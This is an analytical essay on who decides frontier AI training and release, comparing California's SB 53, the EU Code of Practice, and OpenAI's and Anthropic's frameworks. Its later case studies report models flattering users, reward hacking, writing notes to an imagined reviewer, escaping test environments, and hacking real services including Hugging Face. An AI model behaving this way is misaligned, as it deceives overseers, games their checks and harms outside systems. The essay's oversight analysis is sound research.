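California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises such a review and skips it can be fined. Someone therefore has to review the safety findings before the model goes into use, but the clause doesn't specify who, or what they must do if the findings are bad. A chief executive could read the assessment, disagree with it and release the model, provided the framework allowed that. The clause does not mention the decision to train a model.

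SB 53 is vaguer about internal governance. Companies must publish a framework describing how they approach "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure they carry out their risk processes, but they can design those practices themselves. An independent safety committee with a veto would presumably satisfy this requirement, and a programme manager who tracks deadlines might too.

Companies can also change what they have promised. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, the developer could relax a threshold, release a model the next week and explain the change afterwards. Customers and journalists might punish this, but the 30-day clause gives researchers who relied on the old threshold no right to object.

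Under the Code, the decision depends much more directly on the findings. Companies must define measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain in advance how they will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and users can get round safeguards. They may proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

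The Code's rule covers development as well as release, so in principle it applies to training runs. Companies must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, which they can define by the amount of computation or the stage of training. A bad result could oblige the company to stop and fix the problem before continuing. But the full assessment is compulsory only before the model goes on the market and at certain points afterwards, so a company could finish a long training run having done only light, mostly automated checks. The company must repeat the full assessment when something has seriously undermined its case that the risks are acceptable and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

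Since each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, the rule is only as strict as the company makes it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees a benefit in setting the level beforehand, because providers then can't adjust it to suit a particular release. This seems slightly too optimistic, since a company can update its framework. But it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the new text within five business days, so there would at least be a record if it weakened a threshold to save a launch.

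Suppose that three weeks before launch, Kestrel's evaluators find that it gives beginners serious help with a biological weapon. Under the Code, the company can't proceed as planned if this puts Kestrel in a tier that its framework treats as unacceptable without stronger safeguards. Engineers add a filter, the evaluators test again, and the company decides again whether the risk is acceptable. If the evaluators want another month but the executives judge that the filter is good enough, the executives may release Kestrel, though they must give the AI Office a detailed justification. Under SB 53, the outcome depends on what the company promised in its framework. Releasing Kestrel without a safeguard it promised for this level of danger breaks the law. But if it promised only that leaders would consider the results, they can launch after doing so.

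### Who answers for the risk

The Code has the fullest account of who should do what inside a company. Under Commitment 8, companies must assign four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that they have done so properly if they follow this pattern:

- A board committee or other independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risk, meaning that they manage it and lead the response to serious incidents.
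- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit or someone similar gives the board assurance that the system is adequate.

Safety researchers are not on this list. The Code also lets companies assign responsibilities to "relevant operational teams", which would include evaluators but also the engineers who train the model. The executives responsible for the risk run the departments that create it. This makes sense because the head of research is well placed to change a dangerous model, but that executive also has the most to lose from a delay.

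The independent executive is more likely to help researchers. A chief risk officer who isn't responsible for product deadlines risks less by taking bad news to the board. But the post carries a duty to support and monitor, with no power to stop a release. A company could also meet the standard either by appointing a former evaluator, which would give technical safety researchers a senior representative, or by promoting a lawyer from its compliance staff.

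The Code's provisions on resources do more for researchers directly. Management bodies must oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to those who manage risk. An appendix sets out what evaluation teams should have, including enough computing power to repeat tests and engineers to fix bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. The teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. Samwald and colleagues suggest a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant experience as evidence of this expertise. A company can't meet that standard by hiring lobbyists or auditors. It can use outside evaluators for part of the work, and normally must for the most advanced models, but under the Code they supplement internal testing.

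The Model Report must describe the access and resources that the internal evaluation teams received. If Kestrel's evaluators had three days and an outdated version of the model, the company would have to either tell the AI Office or mislead it. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The Code does not explicitly require the report to cover objections from the company's own researchers. A thorough account would include them, but a company could argue that it didn't have to.

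Commitment 8 also covers risk culture. The Code's example signs of a healthy one include freedom to challenge decisions, enough independence for the staff who assess risk, anonymous surveys showing that people feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These come closer to addressing researchers' standing than anything in the American texts. But they are only examples, so a company may point to other signs, and staff who are free to challenge a decision can still only advise.

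### Internal audit and the gaps in current checks

The Code, Illinois's law and the White House accord all mention auditors, but few people have worked out what auditors would do at a frontier AI company. Gomez and colleagues did so in December 2025, describing an internal audit department that could help meet the Code's duty of assurance, led by a chief audit executive who reports to the board. Its auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls, or the company's governance, to verify that the right people made a decision with the right information. Gomez and colleagues think a permanent internal audit chief who can bring in outside specialists would offer the most flexibility.

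According to the paper, current checks are narrow. Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test particular abilities and behaviours, and companies obtain certificates for information security. Gomez and colleagues report little evidence that anyone checks companies' governance as a whole, or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Outside checks also mostly exclude what companies do with their models internally before release. Illinois's audits should fill some of these gaps from 2028, because they will check compliance with SB 315, which requires having and following a framework.

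Internal audit could help researchers when the company ignores its own rules. One of the paper's examples of a reason for an unscheduled review is a deployment without a required safety sign-off. An auditor who reported this to the board would be defending a power that researchers already had. The auditor would find nothing wrong if the company's rules had never required the sign-off.

Timing is also a problem. The paper describes yearly audits as the professional norm and cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Unscheduled reviews are quicker, at six to eight weeks, but give only limited assurance. More frequent audits would keep the findings current but would take people away from safety work for interviews and paperwork. A company that staffed its audit team from its own evaluators would also have fewer people testing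 models, and the paper warns that these recruits may lack independence if they audit controls they recently helped design.

Good governance documents can also hide technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues conclude that governance audits need technical evidence. That need would give auditors a reason to listen to safety researchers, but the auditors would still write the report.

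### What a recorded test is worth

The best argument for documentation duties is that a company can't truthfully report a test it never ran. Before these laws, executives who were short of time could drop an evaluation without explaining why to anyone. Now they need the results, and a written warning is harder to ignore than a conversation with a worried evaluator because the Attorney General or the AI Office might later read it. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company's lawyers have reason to insist that the published summary match what the researchers found. These duties could help a small safety team a lot if it has little influence of its own.

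SB 53's whistleblower rules let employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Developers must comply with their frameworks, so skipping a promised test would count as a breach. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An evaluator could use this channel to get a result to the board after a manager buried it. If the company retaliates and the case goes to court, the employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

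A company can still overrule a test result that it has recorded. A duty to document a finding doesn't stop the person who reads it from deciding that the benefits are worth the risk, or that a new filter has fixed the problem. The ban on misleading statements doesn't cover optimistic ones that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The whistleblower channel may also be too slow, because directors can receive a quarterly report after the company has released the model to customers. SB 53 is also concerned with extreme danger, which it defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who feared something smaller would have to show that the company had broken the law in some other way.

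Experts also disagree about how much disclosure can achieve. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build evidence for later regulation. This is a reasonable plan for a government that doesn't yet know what to require, but it is meant to inform regulators rather than strengthen researchers inside companies. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the result a "foundational but limited regulatory regime" and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

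Executives can still overrule their evaluators, but a written finding can change the argument inside a company. Executives now have to be more careful about overruling evaluators, and some will decide that a delay is easier to defend. How often this happens probably depends on how precise the company's own rules are. A bad test result is hardest to set aside when the company has already published a measurable limit and said what it will do if a model crosses it. If the framework promises only to use judgment, management can weigh the same result against other considerations.

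## Who decides under company safety frameworks

The laws leave it to companies to decide who judges a bad test result, and companies name these people in their safety frameworks. At OpenAI, a staff committee advises the chief executive, who makes the final decision, and the board can intervene afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made the decision jointly. Neither company gives a veto to the researchers who run the tests.

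Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. The versions it lists for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from July to September 2025. Companies rewrite these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so year-old versions aren't reliable evidence of who decides at those three companies now. The table therefore covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

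| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model | Safety staff, sometimes with outside experts | Safety staff, whose results feed into published Risk Reports |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who compile the assessment |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rule, probably unchanged) |
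| Can overrule | Board | Board, through its general authority over management |
| Must be told | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

### From test result to launch at OpenAI

Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, belongs to OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers start with automated evaluations. Each evaluation has a preset score, and reaching it suggests that the model may have crossed a danger threshold. The testers use a version of Kestrel that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

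OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and one with "Critical" capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

Kestrel's results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that Kestrel has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive research, such as laboratory studies. The scores alone don't determine the group's decision, because it also considers how good the tests were.

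If Kestrel has reached High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how someone could cause severe harm with the model, which safeguards would prevent this, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, proposes better ones or a narrower launch. It sends its advice to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

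The group can't delay a launch by withholding its advice. It "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable expectation for any safety team, but it encourages the group to favor less disruptive recommendations.

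The group's one decision right is the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This matters because a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report. In principle, leadership could still go ahead without the group, but doing so quietly would be harder because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, though OpenAI may limit this for highly sensitive information.

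OpenAI has described the group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, but the framework doesn't name them. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, and the role is meant to rotate. Without a list of members, outsiders can't tell how many have tested a model themselves, or whether any are lawyers or product managers.

### The committee above the chief executive

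OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board and that its four leaders would include Sam Altman, the chief executive. In that form, it could hardly have served as a check on him. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

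OpenAI's new safety committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The *Preparedness Framework* divides the powers slightly differently, in that the committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. In both accounts, directors hold real decision rights.

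The committee gained more technical expertise in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano helped found the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He and Kolter can probably follow an argument about a dangerous-capability test. But company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee gets its evidence from the people whose decision it is reviewing. An evaluator who disagreed with the chief executive would have to rely on leadership to mention the disagreement or on a director to ask about it.

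Government has changed one rule for OpenAI's directors, though not through an AI law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let the company become a public benefit corporation. Under the concession the campaign considers most important, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, when they make safety and security decisions. A director could rely on that duty to vote for a delay that cost the company money. The duty gives researchers no direct authority, but it might make directors more willing to listen to them.

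OpenAI has since added more checks below the board. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. These reviews begin much earlier than a launch review, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face incident in July. The post is less clear about who conducts the reviews. It states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* sends every covered deployment to the group. The post may be a loose summary, but if its wording is exact, some of these reviews could happen without the group.

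The same month, OpenAI let in four outside organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

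According to Apollo, if an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts an assessor, the assessor must bring in the company before any substantive conversation. An OpenAI evaluator who felt ignored would therefore have trouble raising concerns with the assessors without management knowing. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

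### Anthropic's second signature

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure that the company designs the policy well and carries it out. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether to deploy it. Before acting on a decision to proceed, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The policy also let employees report breaches anonymously.

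On paper, this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement because the officer takes part in the decision, while OpenAI's committee only advises on it. However, the policy defines the job by its duties and doesn't require its holder to come from the teams that test models. The holder would have a formal share of the final decision, whether they were a safety researcher or an executive from another department. Evaluators who didn't hold the post would have only the right to advise.

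The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous policy's, so the officer and the chief executive probably still decide together. The board approves new versions, according to the job advertisement for the policy's programme manager.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety framework expanded the Trust's role. The Trust can now request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). A Risk Report explains how dangerous Anthropic's models are, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the risk. The Trust can therefore make it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer, but the change did not affect who makes the decision about the model.

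### What happened to the pause

The 2023 policy contained a much simpler rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. No researcher had a veto under this rule, but if a researcher's tests showed that Kestrel had reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, the finding could have had the same effect, because the company had already promised to pause.

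The promise depended on knowing when a model had reached the next level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

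Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

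The threshold for automated research in version 3.4 illustrates the difference. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing scale by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9).

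At that point, the industry-wide list calls for a strong argument that, among other things, neither users nor malicious insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Insiders here include the company's own chief executive. Anthropic's own list consists of ambitious security research, logging and analysis of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and a Risk Report that at least one outside expert reviews. This is a lot of work, much of it for safety researchers, but the list doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop if the strong argument is missing.

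Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. That decision belongs to the company's management. Evaluators could previously ask management to keep its commitment, but now they have to persuade management that a pause is a good idea.

Anthropic did keep commitments meant to hold it to the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. It also discloses more than before. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on unreleased models and a section on reviews before internal deployment. Researchers who worry about internal use now have a regular public document in which their findings can appear.

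OpenAI had loosened its own limit a year earlier, in April 2025. Until then, Fortune (2025) reported, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and lets OpenAI release a model rated High if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one.

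That reading leaves out several conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, find that its own change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. A commercial team that wants a launch can also now cite a competitor's behaviour, an argument that would have been irrelevant under the earlier limit.

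### New versions and new laws

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First Responsible Scaling Policy | Promises a Responsible Scaling Officer and a conditional pause |
| December 2023 | First *Preparedness Framework* | Creates the Safety Advisory Group and sets risk limits |
| April 2025 | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Adds reports on capabilities and safeguards; replaces the "medium risk" limit |
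| August 2025 | EU duties begin | |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Adds disclosure |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Adds Risk Reports; drops the unilateral pause |
| April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.2 | Gives the Trust powers over outside review |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Adds disclosure; puts the legal department in charge of updates |
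| August 2026 | EU enforcement begins; OpenAI announces a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* | |

The Safety Advisory Group dates from the first *Preparedness Framework*, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The group and Anthropic's officer therefore existed, at least on paper, well before any of these legal duties began. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so some of the resemblance between the laws and the companies' practices exists because legislators borrowed from the companies.

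Anthropic and OpenAI each name a law as the reason for a new document. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in its Frontier Compliance Framework, much of which it described as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code.

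OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the company's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and determines which updates it needs. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer, the chief information security officer and executive leadership may all propose updates. For the *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to leadership. With the *Frontier Governance Framework*, regulation clearly created a decision right inside the company, and that right went to the legal department.

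The law may also have brought back a risk category that OpenAI had dropped. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, saying it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm. A year later "harmful manipulation" appeared in its document for regulators, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The practical effect looks modest so far. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. But someone at OpenAI now has to keep working on the problem, and a safety researcher who cares about manipulation could cite that requirement when asking for time and computing power.

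The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It doesn't name who decides what is acceptable, and for details of deployment decisions it refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that gives the chief executive the final decision. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, so breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* may not violate the law. A regulator could argue, however, that the cross-reference makes the appendix part of the designated framework.

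Neither company has cited a law as its reason for changing who decides whether a model goes ahead. Anthropic dropped its pause because of competition. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* after determining that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and after another unreleased model breached Hugging Face. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the rewrite was late by the company's own standard. No post dated from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced a finished version.

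The frameworks of Meta (July 2025), xAI (August) and Google DeepMind (September) all date from within two months of the start of the EU's duties. The dates alone can't show whether the deadline prompted them. Meta fits that explanation poorly because it refused to sign the Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties (PPC Land, 2025).

### Should executives have the last word?

The *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive the final decision but doesn't argue for this arrangement. One argument for it is that a release decision involves security, law and users' needs as well as test results, and a committee of safety specialists isn't chosen to weigh all of these. Another is that if one named person decides, the board knows whom to question or dismiss afterwards. A committee with a veto could also block a model indefinitely without having to answer for the consequences. The EU's Code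 partly reflects this reasoning, since it makes executives responsible for managing the risks in their own departments.

Anthropic has argued more openly for flexibility. It says nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. In 2024 it also admitted several small breaches of its own policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and concluded that its rules needed more room for judgment. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. There can be good reasons to loosen a badly drafted rule, but Anthropic was judging the strictness of a deadline it had itself missed.

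Critics doubt that executives will use their added discretion well. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counts version 3 among the reasons to distrust Anthropic, because it abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objects that the Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly decisions that he thinks show good faith, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos.

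Amodei's examples are relevant, and the blogger agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot in those cases. They are evidence of how the present leadership behaves, but Calvin's complaint is about what would bind that leadership, or its successors, if they wanted to behave differently. A good record doesn't answer that complaint. The problem is worse at OpenAI, where the chief executive appoints the committee that advises him and is free to reject its advice.

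In its policy, Anthropic accepts much of the critics' case and suggests that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine whether each company's safety argument is adequate. Executives would then no longer have the final say on their own models. Binding rules on every developer would also weaken the competitive argument for dropping the pause, and might trigger the commitments that Anthropic has made conditional on what its rivals do. Such regulation would strengthen safety researchers' position, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code goes that far.

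## Training and release decisions, 2024 to 2026

Executives who can overrule their safety staff may still listen to them. The best evidence of whether they do comes from decisions in which a test result or a researcher's doubt gave the company a reason not to do something it wanted to do. Several such decisions have become public since 2024, most of them in 2026. The companies usually explain what they did and why, but they seldom say who decided.

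### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then its leading model, in May 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff had nine days to test the model's safety. The EU's Code of Practice, which did not exist at the time, now recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. If this account is right, the researchers could take a dispute to a senior executive but couldn't settle it themselves. Outsiders don't know whether a longer test would have found anything.

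OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the new version three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

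The testers lost this argument partly because they had only an impression, while the people who favoured the launch had numbers. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. Afterwards the company promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Public embarrassment led to that promise, which no AI law then in force required.

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model, which it had planned to launch the following week. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) relays Sam Altman's announcement that the company needed more time for safety tests. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it after release the way it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update a few months earlier. Altman did not say whether his safety staff had asked for the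 extra time or he had decided on it himself.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations on 9 June 2026, according to DW. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to ensure it complied.

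The government did not specify the danger in its letter. Anthropic thought officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. According to DW, the company said its own tests found only a small number of already-known bugs. Anthropic therefore seems to have judged the risk differently from the government, whose view prevailed.

The suspension lasted 18 days. After intensive talks, the Commerce Department first allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Under its agreement with the government, Anthropic added filters that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to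 a less capable model.

In under three weeks, the government took a leading model off the market and got its safeguards changed. This is a stronger effect on a release than any yet known to have come from SB 53 or the EU's Code. But it did not depend on Anthropic's safety researchers having any authority. Officials raised the problem and gave the order, and the company obeyed. The researchers would have had no influence over the decision on 12 June, whether they thought Fable was safe or reckless. Some of them probably examined the jailbreak and helped build the new filters, but by then they were carrying out the government's decision.

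The order may even have weakened the researchers for a while. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so any foreign nationals on the testing teams lost access to the model just when the government had found fault with it. The order also created work for compliance staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

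The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Anthropic and OpenAI episodes are good evidence that governments can change a release, but they are not evidence that safety researchers gained power, because a company with no safety researchers could have received the same letter.

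### Anthropic's training pauses

Much of the trouble in 2026 began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. Each set of tasks, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, and it may then cheat elsewhere.

Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model learned these behaviors, changed the environments and resumed training.

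By the spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid in case the model learns to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The teams responsible for monitoring and quality rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

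These two decisions are probably the best evidence of influence by technical staff at Anthropic. The company found the problem through its own monitoring, lost training time to the fix, and doesn't mention any outside incident or law as the cause. The certification rule comes close to a decision right, because an environment that fails cannot be used until its owner repairs it. The strength of that right depends on who can grant an exception.

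Anthropic's security team also had a lot of power that spring. In early April it began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes these transfers alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic's post dates the transfers to before the summer's incidents, so those incidents can't have prompted them.

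Security incidents prompted the later pauses. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three separate cybersecurity tests. An outside testing environment had an internet connection that Anthropic had not intended. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During the pause it built a monitor to detect models trying to escape. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still awaited human review.

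Anthropic says it began the investigation that uncovered its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Anthropic's safety staff had not predicted the incidents at their company. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Researchers who have a veto can't use it against a problem that the tests have missed.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags from its automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss. It doesn't say whether the reviewers were careless, overworked or under pressure to keep training on schedule, and each would call for a different remedy.

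Anthropic has since deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. Safety researchers at Anthropic can now cite this result when they argue for slowing down or holding back a doubtful environment, whereas OpenAI's testers in 2025 had only a feeling that something was off.

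### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two separate reasons. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August, the company's tests suggested that Astra, a different model, might be dangerously good at hacking.

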